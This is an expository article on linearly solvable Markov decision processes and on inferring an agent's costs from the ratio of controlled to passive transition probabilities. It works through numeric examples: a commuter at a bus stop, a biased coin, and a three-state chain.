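# Linearly solvable Markov decision processes and what the ratio of controlled to passive transitions reveals about costs

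## Inferring costs from observed state changes

A linearly solvable Markov decision process (LMDP) is a mathematical model of an agent that moves from state to state under uncertainty and tries to keep its total cost low. The agent directly chooses the probabilities of its next state and incurs a cost that increases as those probabilities move further from what they would be without control. Emanuel Todorov, then a cognitive scientist at the University of California San Diego, introduced the model in *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems* (2006). Its original purpose was to make good controllers easier to compute, but an observer can also use it to infer an agent's costs from its movements.

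The observer compares two sets of probabilities. The passive dynamics, p(x'|x), are the probabilities of moving from the current state x to the next state x' when the agent does nothing to influence the transition. The controlled dynamics, u(x'|x), are the probabilities of the same transitions when the agent acts. If a rat wandering aimlessly would turn left at a fork half the time, and a particular rat turns left nine times in ten, the difference is evidence about what is down each path and how much the rat cares about it.

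### Markov decision processes

In an ordinary Markov decision process (MDP), a state x contains all the information about the present that affects what happens next. The agent chooses an action a, incurs an immediate cost ℓ(x,a), and moves to a next state x' with probability p(x'|x,a). The process is called "Markov" because these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. Many papers describe rewards to maximise instead, which are costs with the sign reversed.

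Take a commuter at a bus stop for whom every minute on the way to work costs 1. In any given minute a bus comes with probability 0.2, and the ride then takes 4 minutes. Walking takes 10. The next minute costs 1 whether the commuter waits or walks, so the immediate cost is no guide at all. What the commuter needs is the cost-to-go v(x), the expected total cost from state x onward under the best possible behaviour. It satisfies the Bellman equation:

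v(x) = minₐ { ℓ(x,a) + E[v(x')] }

Here E[v(x')] is the average cost-to-go of the next state, weighted by the transition probabilities for action a. For a commuter who waits, the equation is v = 1 + 0.8v + 0.2 × 4, because the commuter has a 0.8 probability of still being at the stop a minute later. The solution is v = 9. Walking takes 10 minutes, so waiting is optimal and the cost-to-go at the stop is 9. If the walk took 8 minutes, walking would be optimal.

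The number of possible futures grows exponentially with time, as Todorov notes in *Efficient computation of optimal actions* (2009), and the cost-to-go is useful because it summarises them in a single number per state. That number is hard to compute because the unknown v appears on both sides of the equation, inside a minimisation on one side. The usual algorithms therefore start from a guess and improve it over many rounds. The number of states can also be enormous. A grid with ten points along each of six dimensions, enough for three joint angles and their speeds, has a million.

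### KL divergence

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. For each outcome, take the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, then average these logarithms using the first distribution as weights:

KL(u||p) = Σ u(x') log [ u(x') / p(x') ]

The result is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. In an LMDP, this quantity, computed at the current state, is the control cost. The total cost of each step is the control cost plus a state cost q(x), which depends only on the current state.

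Todorov illustrates the trade-off with a coin. Heads costs 1, tails costs nothing, and the coin is fair if left alone. The agent may bias the coin, but pays the KL divergence from the fair coin to the biased one. Suppose it lowers the probability of heads to 0.27. With natural logarithms the control cost is 0.27 × log(0.27/0.5) + 0.73 × log(0.73/0.5), which is −0.17 + 0.28, or about 0.11. The same sum for a few other choices gives:

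| Probability of heads | Control cost | Expected state cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.27 | 0.38 |
| 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.10 | 0.47 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |

The best probability of heads is 0.27. The agent could rule out heads, but the control cost would exceed the saving. Optimal behaviour in an LMDP therefore keeps some of the randomness of the passive dynamics, whereas an ordinary MDP always has an optimal rule that picks one action in each state.

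Todorov's 2006 paper interprets the control cost as a price. Before each transition, the controller sets the amount it will pay for each possible next state, equal to that state's log ratio. A negative amount means the controller collects. When the controlled probability of heads is 0.27, the controller pays about 0.38 if the coin lands tails and collects about 0.62 if it lands heads. Its average payment is the 0.11 in the table.

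Under this definition, any attempt to produce an outcome that has zero probability under the passive dynamics has infinite cost. The agent can make possible transitions more or less likely, but it cannot jump straight to its goal or walk through a wall if the passive dynamics rule out those moves.

### The inverse problem

The inverse problem is to infer costs from observed behaviour, whereas the forward problem is to find the best behaviour given the costs. Its two common names are "inverse optimal control" and "inverse reinforcement learning", which *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) traces to Rudolf Kalman in 1964 and Stuart Russell in 1998, respectively. Kalman was concerned with the stability of control systems, and his approach used no behavioural data. Economists separately arrived at much the same problem by modelling how people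 make a series of choices over time. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys both traditions and finds that their mathematics has largely converged.

Copying behaviour is enough to reproduce it, but inferring the costs behind it can also help predict what happens when circumstances change, because the costs may still apply. Denmark, for instance, has long taxed new cars heavily and with little variation, so past data could not show directly what a lower tax would do. Economists estimated car owners' preferences under the existing tax, then computed how the same owners would behave under other taxes. Neuroscientists, by contrast, infer costs because they want to know what cost the brain minimises when it moves an arm.

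Behaviour in an ordinary MDP does not determine the costs, because a large set of cost functions makes the same behaviour optimal. Ng and Russell (2000) called this degeneracy in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. For example, if every cost is zero, all behaviour is optimal, including whatever the observer saw. A commuter who waits for the bus instead of walking may be in no hurry. Doubling every cost would not change the commuter's choice, and neither would making the walk more unpleasant.

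There is a subtler family of alternatives. Choose any function h of the state and replace the cost ℓ(x,a) by

ℓ(x,a) + h(x) − E[h(x')]

The modified cost of moving from state x to state x' adds h(x) and subtracts h(x'). Along any route these terms cancel in pairs, leaving only the first and the last. If h is zero at the destination, the total cost of every plan from a given starting state increases by the same amount, so the best plan stays the best. Rawat and Rust give the version for discounted problems, in which later costs count for less. This change is usually called potential-based shaping.

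It can produce commuters with quite different preferences. Let h be 4 for sitting on the bus and zero elsewhere. A minute of waiting then costs 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0.2, and the ride costs 4 + 4 = 8. This second commuter hardly minds waiting but dislikes buses. The cost-to-go at the stop is still 9, so the second commuter also waits, and no amount of data from this timetable could tell the two apart. If the bus company cuts its service so that a bus comes in any given minute with probability 1/8, the first commuter faces an expected cost of 12 for waiting and walks instead. The second faces 9.6 and stays at the stop.

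Ng and Russell dealt with degeneracy by a rule of thumb that favours, among all the costs that fit, those under which the observed behaviour beats its alternatives by a wide margin. Standard linear programming can solve the resulting problem, and the rule excludes the zero cost, under which all behaviours do equally well. But the preference for a wide margin comes from the analyst, not the data.

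Partly random behaviour is more informative. If people choose better actions more often but not always, their choice frequencies show how much better one action is than another, as well as which is best. But *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) shows that under the usual model of such choices, the costs are still uncertain by exactly the function h above. Counting the unknowns makes this plausible. A state with three actions has three unknown costs but only two independent choice probabilities, since the probabilities must sum to one, so one number per state is missing. Economists often supply it by assuming they know the cost of one action in each state. If that assumption is wrong, the model can still fit the data perfectly but make wrong predictions for new circumstances.

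An LMDP instead supplies the missing information by fixing the control cost in advance as a KL divergence, so the only unknown for each state is its cost.

### Observing states without actions

Many records of behaviour contain no actions. A collar on a deer and a GPS receiver in a taxi log positions every few minutes. Motion capture records a person's joint positions but not the muscle commands that produced them. In each case, the observer has a collection of pairs (x, x'), where x is a state and x' is the state that followed it.

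In an ordinary MDP, an observer who sees only the states loses information, because different actions can lead to the same next state. *Inverse Optimal Control with Linearly-Solvable MDPs* (Dvijotham and Todorov, 2010) uses a test problem of this kind, a grid in which each action reaches the intended neighbouring square with probability 0.9 and otherwise reaches one of the other neighbours. A step north may be a successful attempt to go north or a failed attempt to go east. The observer has to distinguish these cases before inferring costs.

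In an LMDP, the action is the probability distribution over next states, so an observer has no separate command to recover. The observer can estimate this distribution from enough observed transitions out of the same state. The transitions need not form an unbroken path, so tracking data with gaps is suitable. Dvijotham and Todorov contrast this with earlier inverse methods, which needed whole trajectories.

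Inferring costs this way still depends on defining the states correctly. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on travel behaviour, warns that when the model omits part of the state, the inferred reward can reflect people's beliefs or the constraints on them. If the data record only positions, a lorry driver who avoids a bridge because of its weight limit will look like a driver who dislikes bridges.

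### Origins of the linearly solvable class

The LMDP uses a transformation that is older than the model. It replaces the cost-to-go v(x) with the exponential of its negative, z(x) = exp(−v(x)), which Todorov named the desirability because it is large where the cost-to-go is small. In some problems this makes a nonlinear Bellman equation linear, and so far easier for computers to solve. *Linear Theory for Control of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (Kappen, 2005) attributes this logarithmic transformation, v(x) = −log z(x), to the physicist Erwin Schrödinger and its first use in control theory to Wendell Fleming.

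In 1982 Fleming and Sanjoy Mitter published *Optimal control and nonlinear filtering for nondegenerate diffusion processes*. Filtering means estimating the hidden state of a noisy system from measurements. According to *Adaptive importance sampling for control and inference* (2015), Fleming and Mitter observed that inference about a certain class of randomly drifting systems is equivalent to an optimal control problem. This equivalence also matters for inferring costs from observed state changes, because it puts costs and probabilities in the same equations.

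Kappen studied control of systems that move continuously under random noise. A transformation makes the equation for the cost-to-go linear if noise and control cost are inversely related, so that control cost is low in directions where the noise is strong and high where it is weak. The solution is then an average over simulated paths of the uncontrolled system, with more weight on low-cost paths. This approach is known as path integral control. *Bound-Optimized Task Choice for Path Integral Control* (2026) starts from the same transformation and condition on the noise.

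In 2006, Todorov extended linearity to discrete states, where the controller rescales the transition probabilities of a Markov chain and incurs a cost equal to the KL divergence between the new and original probabilities. According to Todorov, the discrete theory had no precursors. The 2009 paper showed that the continuous problems are limiting cases of the discrete ones and listed the inverse problem among nine applications.

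This approach was attractive partly because it was fast. Earlier inverse methods repeatedly solved the forward problem for a guessed cost, adjusting the guess each time to better match the data. For a complicated physical system, solving the forward problem even once may be infeasible. Dvijotham and Todorov recall that Pieter Abbeel and colleagues tried such a method on aerobatic helicopter flight, abandoned it, and instead recorded reference trajectories from human radio pilots. In an LMDP, the optimal transitions have a closed form once the cost-to-go is known, so an algorithm can fit the cost-to-go directly to the data and then compute the state cost. Dvijotham and Todorov's algorithm, OptV, does this by minimizing a convex function, so the search cannot get stuck in a false minimum.

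In an ordinary Markov decision process (MDP), a continuum of costs and costs-to-go can explain the same observed behaviour, a problem known as degeneracy. In a linearly solvable MDP, the behaviour determines both uniquely if the observer knows the passive dynamics and the agent can impose any transition probabilities it likes on the states within reach. Both assumptions may fail for a deer on a hillside or a driver in traffic. The observer therefore has to work out what the ratio of controlled to passive transition probabilities reveals about costs, and when that inference is reliable.

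## How a KL control cost makes optimal transitions a reweighting of passive ones

In a linearly solvable Markov decision process (LMDP), each step costs q(x) + KL(u||p). Once the agent knows the cost-to-go of each possible next state, a formula gives the optimal transition probabilities, so the agent does not have to compare possible actions as it would in most decision problems. The formula multiplies each passive probability by the desirability of the state it leads to, then rescales the products to sum to one.

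### Deriving the optimal transitions

Suppose the agent already knows the cost-to-go v(x') of every state it could reach next. The Bellman equation for an LMDP is

v(x) = minᵤ { q(x) + Σ u(x'|x) log [ u(x'|x) / p(x'|x) ] + Σ u(x'|x) v(x') }

where both sums run over the next state x'. The agent may choose any probability distribution that meets the support condition, which is that u(x'|x) = 0 wherever p(x'|x) = 0.

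Both sums are averages under u, so they combine into one. In terms of the desirability, v(x') = −log z(x'), and the two sums together equal

Σ u(x'|x) log [ u(x'|x) / ( p(x'|x) z(x') ) ]

This resembles a KL divergence between u and the product pz, except that the products do not sum to one. Their sum is

G[z](x) = Σ p(x'|x) z(x')

which is the average desirability of the next state under the passive dynamics. Dividing the products by G[z](x) turns them into a proper probability distribution, and subtracting log G[z](x) outside the sum compensates for the division. The Bellman equation becomes

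v(x) = minᵤ { q(x) − log G[z](x) + KL( u || pz/G[z] ) }

The first two terms do not depend on u. The third is zero when u equals pz/G[z] and positive otherwise, so there is exactly one optimal choice:

u*(x'|x) = p(x'|x) z(x') / G[z](x)

The cost of the current state does not appear in this formula because the agent incurs it whatever it does next. The current state affects the optimal transition probabilities only through the passive probabilities. If every cost-to-go is finite, every z(x') is positive, so the optimal agent gives positive probability to every transition that the passive dynamics allow.

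Todorov's biased coin illustrates the formula. Heads costs 1 and tails costs nothing, so z is e⁻¹ = 0.368 for heads and 1 for tails. The passive dynamics are a fair coin, so each z is multiplied by 0.5. The products are 0.184 and 0.5, and their sum G[z] is 0.684. The optimal probability of heads is therefore 0.184/0.684 = 0.27. The minimum total cost is −log 0.684 = 0.38, the smallest total in the table of trial values given earlier.

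In 2006 Todorov derived the same result with Lagrange multipliers, a standard method for minimising under a constraint. At the minimum, the log ratio log [u(x'|x)/p(x'|x)] plus the cost-to-go v(x') is the same for every reachable next state. If the sum were lower for one state than for another, the agent could lower its total cost by moving a little probability from the second to the first. For the coin, the sum is 0.38 + 0 = 0.38 for tails and −0.62 + 1 = 0.38 for heads.

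Dvijotham and Todorov (2012), in *Linearly Solvable Optimal Control*, note that statisticians had already used the same minimisation to characterise Bayesian inference. If p is a prior distribution and z is the likelihood of some evidence, then u* is the posterior. An agent that prefers tails therefore gives tails the same probability that an observer would, starting from even odds, after seeing evidence e times as likely under tails as under heads.

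So far the KL divergence has had a weight of 1 relative to the state cost. In general the KL weight is 1/β. The desirability is then exp(−βv(x)), and the formula for u* keeps its form. With a weight of 1/3 (β = 3), the optimal probability of heads falls from 0.27 to 0.05. As β grows, the agent concentrates on the best reachable states, as in an ordinary decision problem, and as β shrinks towards zero the coin becomes fair again. The weight is 1 in what follows.

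### The linear Bellman equation

The derivation assumed that the agent knew the cost-to-go. To find it, put u* back into the Bellman equation. The KL term vanishes and leaves v(x) = q(x) − log G[z](x), or, after taking the exponential of minus both sides,

z(x) = exp(−q(x)) G[z](x)

This equation no longer contains a minimisation, and it is linear in the unknown z because the operation G is a weighted average. If the process ends at goal states, z is exp(−q) there, and we can solve for z at all the other states with linear algebra. The solution is unique if the passive dynamics can reach a goal from every state.

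A small example, which later sections use again, has three states: A, B and a goal G, where the process ends. From A, the passive dynamics lead back to A or on to B with probability 1/2 each. From B, they lead back to A or on to G with probability 1/2 each. Each step taken from A or B costs ln 2, and G costs nothing. Since exp(−ln 2) = 1/2, the equations are

z(A) = ½ [ ½ z(A) + ½ z(B) ]

z(B) = ½ [ ½ z(A) + ½ z(G) ], with z(G) = 1

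The first equation simplifies to z(B) = 3z(A). Putting that into the second gives z(A) = 1/11 and z(B) = 3/11. The optimal transitions follow by reweighting:

| Transition | Passive probability | Desirability of next state | Product | Optimal probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to A | 1/2 | 1/11 | 1/22 | 1/4 |
| A to B | 1/2 | 3/11 | 3/22 | 3/4 |
| B to A | 1/2 | 1/11 | 1/22 | 1/12 |
| B to G | 1/2 | 1 | 11/22 | 11/12 |

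The optimal cost-to-go from A is ln 11, or about 2.40. An agent that followed the passive dynamics would incur no control cost, but it would take six steps on average to reach G, for an expected state cost of 4.16. An agent that always went from A to B to G would take two steps, with a state cost of 1.39 and a control cost of 1.39, for a total of 2.77. The optimal agent takes about 2.5 steps on average, with an expected state cost of 1.76 and an expected control cost of 0.63.

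For larger problems, a computer can start with z = 1 everywhere and repeatedly apply the right-hand side of the linear equation. In the example, five rounds give 0.102 and 0.279, close to the exact values of 0.091 and 0.273. Convergence is faster when state costs are large, and in Todorov's simulations on randomly generated problems, the number of rounds did not grow systematically with the number of states. Solving an LMDP takes about half as much work as one round of policy iteration, a standard method for ordinary MDPs that alternates between computing the cost-to-go of a trial policy and improving that policy. Todorov compared the methods on a simulated car that must park on a hill, with position and speed divided into a 101-by-101 grid. Iterating the linear equation was about 10 times faster than policy iteration and 100 times faster than value iteration, another standard method, and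 all three produced equally good controllers.

When state costs are very large, control costs hardly matter and the cost-to-go approaches a count of steps. Todorov used this to compute shortest paths through a map of 190,914 internet routers. The passive dynamics were a random walk on the network, and every step cost 40. Dividing the cost-to-go by 40 and rounding down gave the right path length for every router, and the computation was about five times faster than dynamic programming. State costs can't be made arbitrarily large, because a computer rounds the exponential of a large enough negative number to zero.

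At moderate costs, v also depends on how many good routes there are. In another of Todorov's examples, an agent takes a random walk on a graph and incurs a cost of 1 per step until it reaches the goal. At one state every available move is equally good, so the agent can follow the passive dynamics, and its cost-to-go is the number of steps to the goal. At a second state only one move is good, and the agent incurs a control cost of 0.6 to favour it. An optimal agent therefore prefers states where a mistake does little harm, even though the state costs don't encode that preference.

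Linearity also lets an agent reuse old solutions. Esterhuysen and Jonsson (2026), in *The Terminal Representation in Reinforcement Learning*, compute a table with a row for each ordinary state and a column for each goal. An entry is large if the passive dynamics are likely to lead from that state to that goal at low cost. The agent finds z at every ordinary state by multiplying each column by the exponential of minus its goal's cost and adding the columns. If the goals' costs change, the agent only has to repeat this last step. The three-state example has one goal, so its table has one column, (1/11, 3/11).

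The linear method also applies to some ordinary MDPs. Todorov treats each ordinary action as a probability distribution over next states, then solves for passive probabilities and a state cost that give each distribution the cost of the original action. The resulting LMDP also lets the agent choose distributions that no original action produces, so its solution is only an approximation. On the problem of when to repair a machine with 100 levels of wear, the approximate policy performed 0.9% worse than the best one, whereas a random policy performed 64% worse.

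### Finite, endless and discounted problems

The three-state example is a first-exit problem, in which costs add up until the agent reaches a goal. Todorov gives the corresponding equations for the three other usual ways of adding up costs:

| Problem | Equation for z | Optimal transitions are proportional to |
|---|---|---|
| First exit | z = exp(−q) G[z] | p(x'\|x) z(x') |
| Finite horizon | zₜ = exp(−qₜ) G[zₜ₊₁] | p(x'\|x) zₜ₊₁(x') |
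| Average cost | exp(−c) z = exp(−q) G[z] | p(x'\|x) z(x') |
| Discounted cost | z = exp(−q) G[z^γ] | p(x'\|x) z(x')^γ |

With a finite horizon, the process stops at a fixed time, and the agent works backwards step by step from the final costs. Its transitions therefore depend on the time left as well as the state. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) has the same kind of backward recursion. There the passive process is a Markov chain that stands for a language model's original output, each pair of successive symbols earns a reward, and a KL penalty keeps the adjusted output close to the original.

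If the process never ends, the total cost is usually infinite, so the agent minimises the average cost per step, c. Then v measures how much worse it is to start from one state than from another, and z is again exp(−v). Finding z is now an eigenvalue problem, because the operation on the right-hand side must multiply z by an unknown constant, exp(−c). The relevant solution has the largest eigenvalue. If someone tosses the biased coin forever, the eigenvalue is 0.684, the average of z over the two sides, and the average cost per toss is −log 0.684 = 0.38, the same as for a single toss.

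Todorov (2014) adds a formula in *Linearly-Solvable Stochastic Optimal Control Problems* for how often the optimal agent visits each state in the long run. The frequency is z(x) multiplied by a second vector r(x), which solves the same eigenvalue problem with the transitions reversed. For the coin, r is equal on both sides, so visits are proportional to z alone, and heads comes up 27% of the time.

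Discounting multiplies the cost of each later step by another factor of γ, which is below 1. The agent then acts on γv(x') rather than v(x'), and the equation contains z raised to the power γ, so it can no longer be solved as a single linear system. Todorov found that repeated substitution still converged quickly. The optimal transitions are still a reweighting of the passive ones. With γ = 0.9, the coin's optimal probability of heads is 0.29 instead of 0.27, because the agent gives slightly less weight to the cost that follows heads. Comparing u* with p in a discounted problem therefore shows the effect of γv.

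### Probabilities of whole paths

The linear equation says that G[z](x) = exp(q(x)) z(x). Using this to replace G[z] in the formula for the optimal transitions gives

u*(x'|x) = exp(−q(x)) p(x'|x) z(x') / z(x)

Now multiply these probabilities along a path x₀, x₁, …, x_T that ends at a goal. Each z in the middle of the path appears once above the line and once below it, and cancels. What remains is

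P*(path) = P(path) × exp( −Σ q(xₜ) ) / z(x₀)

where P(path) is the probability of the path under the passive dynamics and the sum covers every state on it, including the goal. Optimal control thus reweights whole paths in the same way as single steps. It multiplies the passive probability of each path by the exponential of minus its state cost, and then normalises.

In the three-state example, the direct path from A through B to G has passive probability 1/4 and costs 2 ln 2, so its weight is 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16. Dividing by z(A) = 1/11 gives 11/16, which is also the product of the two optimal step probabilities, 3/4 and 11/12. The paths A–A–A–B–G and A–B–A–B–G both take four steps, so they have the same passive probability and the same cost. Each therefore has an optimal probability of 11/256, even though the agent makes different moves along them.

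The probabilities of all the paths must sum to one, so z(x₀) is the sum of their weights. In other words,

z(x₀) = E[ exp( −Σ q(xₜ) ) ]

where the average is over paths of the passive dynamics. This is the path-integral form of the solution. There is one path of two steps from A to G, one of three steps, two of four, three of five and five of six, and the counts continue as the Fibonacci numbers. A path of n steps has weight 1/4ⁿ. The sum 1/16 + 1/64 + 2/256 + 3/1024 + … comes to 1/11, the value that the linear equations gave.

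The path-integral form lets a learner estimate the optimal cost-to-go by watching an uncontrolled system. The learner records many passive paths from a state, averages the exponential of minus each path's total state cost, and takes minus the logarithm of that average. It doesn't need to know the transition probabilities or try any controls. The method is slow when the passive dynamics rarely reach low-cost states, because a few low-cost paths then dominate the average. Todorov's alternative, Z-learning, updates the estimate after each transition. On a grid with obstacles, it learned faster than Q-learning, which has to learn a value for every action in every state.

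Hammoud (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning, Optimal Control, and Bayesian Filtering in Data Assimilation*, proves the result for paths without using the Bellman equation. Suppose an agent can choose any distribution over paths of a fixed length and wants to minimise the expected state cost plus the KL divergence from the passive distribution. The reweighted distribution is the only minimiser, provided that its own expected cost and KL divergence are finite. The proof is the same as for a single step, with paths in place of next states. Hammoud is interested in weather forecasting and similar tasks, where the passive dynamics are a forecast model and exp(−q) is the likelihood of the measurements at each time. The optimal distribution over paths is then the Bayesian estimate of what the weather did. Hammoud also notes that the linear recursion requires control to act directly on the next-state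 probabilities, which an agent limited to a few noisy actions may not be able to do.

Taking logarithms in the path formula shows that the optimal agent's most likely path minimises the total of q(x) − log p(x'|x). Todorov interprets this as a deterministic problem in which each transition has a fixed cost that is higher the rarer the transition is under the passive dynamics. Finding one best path is often much easier than finding z everywhere. In the example, the most likely path is the direct one, with a total of 4 ln 2.

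### Diffusions

Arms, cars and animals move continuously. The usual model for random continuous motion is a diffusion, in which a steady drift and random noise push the state at every instant. In one dimension, with a control u added,

dx = a(x) dt + u dt + σ dω

where a(x) is the drift, dω is the noise and σ is its size. Over a short time h, the passive dynamics carry the state to a Gaussian distribution with mean x + ha(x) and variance hσ². The control moves the mean by hu and leaves the variance alone.

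For two Gaussians with the same variance, the KL divergence is the squared difference between the means divided by twice the variance. Here that is (hu)²/(2hσ²), or

h × u²/(2σ²)

This is a quadratic control cost, which engineers commonly use as a measure of energy, accumulated over time h. An LMDP with small time steps therefore becomes a familiar control problem that meets Kappen's condition on the noise, with the weight on the control cost fixed at 1/σ².

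An agent in a diffusion can shift the Gaussian but not reshape it, whereas an agent in an LMDP could do either. The difference disappears as h shrinks. Over a very short distance log z is nearly a straight line, and multiplying a Gaussian by the exponential of a straight line only shifts it, by the variance times the slope. Reweighting by z therefore moves the mean by hσ² times the slope of log z, and the optimal control is

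u*(x) = σ² × (slope of log z at x) = −σ² × (slope of v at x)

The agent pushes towards lower cost-to-go, and harder where v is steeper. The linear Bellman equation becomes a linear differential equation,

q(x) z(x) = a(x) z'(x) + (σ²/2) z''(x)

where z' and z'' are the first and second derivatives of z. Without the tie between noise and price, this equation would not be linear. If control cost Ru²/2 for some other price R, the equation for v would contain the square of its slope divided by 2R. Substituting v = −log z produces a second squared term, from the noise, with the opposite sign and a coefficient of σ²/2. The two cancel only if R = 1/σ².

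Suppose a particle on a line starts at distance x from a goal, has no drift, and pays a state cost of 1/2 per unit of time, with σ = 1. The solution is z = exp(−x), so the cost-to-go is x, and the agent pushes the particle towards the goal at a constant speed of 1. If σ is 2 instead, the control cost of any given speed falls to a quarter. The agent then pushes at speed 2, and the cost-to-go halves. More noise makes the task easier in this model, unlike in most machines. Todorov acknowledges this coupling between noise and control cost as a limitation and suggests raising the state costs to compensate for it in part.

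In several dimensions, the noise and the control must also act in the same directions. A point mass under random forces meets this condition if the agent can apply forces along the same axes, because both then change the velocity directly and the position only indirectly. A car that can accelerate and brake but not steer fails it if gusts push the car sideways. Dvijotham and Todorov regard this condition as the key restriction on the whole class. In discrete problems, the agent must be able to produce every transition that can occur by chance, and no others.

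### Attitudes to risk

The agents so far minimise expected cost and are indifferent to how much the cost varies. *A Unifying Framework for Linearly Solvable Control* (Dvijotham and Todorov, 2012) allows for other attitudes to risk by replacing the KL divergence with a Rényi divergence. Rényi divergences are a family of measures of the difference between two distributions, with a parameter that here sets the agent's attitude to risk. The agent avoids variable costs when the parameter is positive and seeks them when it is negative, and the limit at zero is the ordinary LMDP. The Bellman equation remains linear after a slightly different exponential transformation.

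In a simulation from their review, controllers had to drive as high as possible on terrain with a tall, steep hill and a lower, gentler one. The steep hill was riskier because a small push near the top could send the vehicle a long way down. The risk-seeking controller spent more of its time on the steep hill, the risk-averse one chose the gentle hill, and the neutral one divided its time about evenly between them.

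For every value of the parameter, the optimal transitions are the passive ones multiplied by exp(−v(x')) and normalised, where v now includes the adjustment for risk. But the relation between v and the state cost depends on the parameter, so an observer must know the agent's attitude to risk to convert one into the other.

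## What the log transition ratio contains

The formula for the optimal transitions starts from costs and ends with behaviour. An observer has to go the other way, and logarithms make this easy. In a first-exit problem, the optimal transitions satisfy

u*(x'|x) = exp(−q(x)) p(x'|x) z(x') / z(x)

Divide both sides by p(x'|x), take logarithms and replace log z with −v:

log [ u*(x'|x) / p(x'|x) ] = v(x) − q(x) − v(x')

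The left-hand side is the log transition ratio, R(x,x'). It is positive for transitions the agent makes more often than the passive dynamics would, and negative for those it makes less often. An observer who knows the passive dynamics can compute R(x,x') from the agent's behaviour alone. On the right-hand side, two terms depend only on the current state and one only on the next state.

The same steps give a version for each of the other ways of adding up costs:

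| Problem | Log transition ratio |
|---|---|
| First exit | v(x) − q(x) − v(x') |
| Finite horizon | vₜ(x) − qₜ(x) − vₜ₊₁(x') |
| Average cost | v(x) − q(x) + c − v(x') |
| Discounted cost | v(x) − q(x) − γv(x') |
| Discounted cost with KL weight 1/β | β[v(x) − q(x) − γv(x')] |

The average cost per step, c, appears in the equation v(x) + c = q(x) − log G[z](x), which *Online Markov decision processes with Kullback-Leibler control cost* (2014) gives in slightly different notation. *Model-Free Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Logistic Regression* (Uchibe, 2017) derives the last line of the table for rewards instead of costs.

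### Recovering values and costs

In the three-state example, the agent starts at A and passes through B to reach the goal G. Suppose an observer knows the passive and optimal probabilities and that G has zero cost, but not the costs of A and B.

| Transition | Passive probability | Optimal probability | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to A | 1/2 | 1/4 | −0.693 |
| A to B | 1/2 | 3/4 | 0.405 |
| B to A | 1/2 | 1/12 | −1.792 |
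| B to G | 1/2 | 11/12 | 0.606 |

The observer first compares two transitions out of the same state. Both log ratios contain the same v(x) and q(x), so subtracting one from the other leaves only the difference between the two next states' costs-to-go. Out of B, the difference is 0.606 + 1.792 = 2.398, which is v(A) − v(G). Since v(G) is zero, v(A) is 2.398, or ln 11. Out of A, the difference is 0.405 + 0.693 = 1.099, which is v(A) − v(B), so v(B) is 1.299, or ln(11/3).

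The state cost is what remains:

q(x) = v(x) − v(x') − R(x,x')

For the transition from B to G, this is 1.299 − 0 − 0.606 = 0.693, so q(B) = ln 2. The transition from B to A gives the same answer, 1.299 − 2.398 + 1.792 = 0.693. For the transition from A to itself, the two values cancel and the log ratio is −q(A), so q(A) is also ln 2. In a first-exit problem, then, the observer can read a state's cost from how often the agent stays there. The agent stays exp(−q) times as often as it would under the passive dynamics, which is half as often in this example.

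Adding the ratios along a path gives a third kind of information. The intermediate values cancel, as they did in the formula for whole paths, and the sum is

v(start) − v(end) − (state costs paid on the way)

where the state costs include the first state but not the last. For the path A–B–G, the ratios add up to 1.01, which is ln 11 − 2 ln 2. If a path returns to its starting point, the two remaining values also cancel, and the sum is minus the total state cost of the loop. The loop A–B–A gives 0.405 − 1.792 = −1.386, so A and B together cost 2 ln 2. This works without estimating v.

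This sum can also be interpreted using Todorov's prices, under which the controller pays the log ratio of whichever transition occurs. Along A–B–G, the state costs are 1.39 and the prices are 1.01. Along the slower path A–A–B–G, the state costs are 2.08 and the prices are only 0.32. Each path totals 2.40, the cost-to-go from A. With these prices, the optimal agent pays the same total on every path to the goal.

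Uchibe warns against mistaking the right-hand side of the identity for a temporal-difference error, which many learning algorithms use to correct their value estimates. A temporal-difference error compares v(x) with the full cost of a step plus the value of the next state. The right-hand side includes only the state cost, and the log ratio accounts for the rest of the step's cost.

### Why one ratio is not a cost

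The log ratio of a transition depends on the alternatives available from the starting state, so it is not simply a score for how much the agent likes making that transition. The ratio is −1.792 for B to A and −0.693 for A to A, although both transitions lead to the same state and start from states with the same cost. The agent avoids A more strongly from B because it has a better option there, which is to move directly to the goal. The ratio for A to B is positive even though B has the same cost as A.

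The probabilities out of each state must sum to one, so an agent that raises the probability of one transition has to lower that of another. A negative log ratio may therefore mean only that the agent had a better option. At a state where all the next states are equally good, every log ratio is zero, however costly that state is.

The average of the log ratio under the agent's own transition probabilities is, by definition, KL(u*||p), the control cost at that state. At A it is ¼ × (−0.693) + ¾ × 0.405 = 0.13, and at B it is 0.41. The control cost is higher at B because its possible next states differ more in value. One is the goal and the other is the worst state in the problem.

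For systems that move continuously, the log ratio over a short time step mostly reflects the change in cost-to-go. In the previous section's example, the particle's cost-to-go v equals its distance x from the goal, and its state cost q is 1/2 per unit of time. Over a time step of 0.01, the log ratio is x − x′ − 0.005. Random noise typically moves the particle by about 0.1 in that time, so the change in cost-to-go is about 20 times the state cost. An observer with frequent but noisy measurements can therefore estimate the slope of v much more easily than q.

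### Constants and units

Even with perfect knowledge of u* and p, the observer can't recover every number in the model. Adding a constant k to v everywhere changes v(x) and v(x') together, and the effect on the ratio depends on the problem. Provided that the states are connected in a way described below, behaviour leaves only these constants open:

| Problem | Undetermined part of v | Undetermined part of q |
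|---|---|---|
| First exit | One constant, fixed by the cost of any one goal | The same constant at goals, nothing elsewhere |
| Average cost | One constant, with no effect on anything | One constant, added to c as well |
| Discounted cost | A constant k | The constant (1 − γ)k |
| Finite horizon | One constant per time step | One constant per time step |

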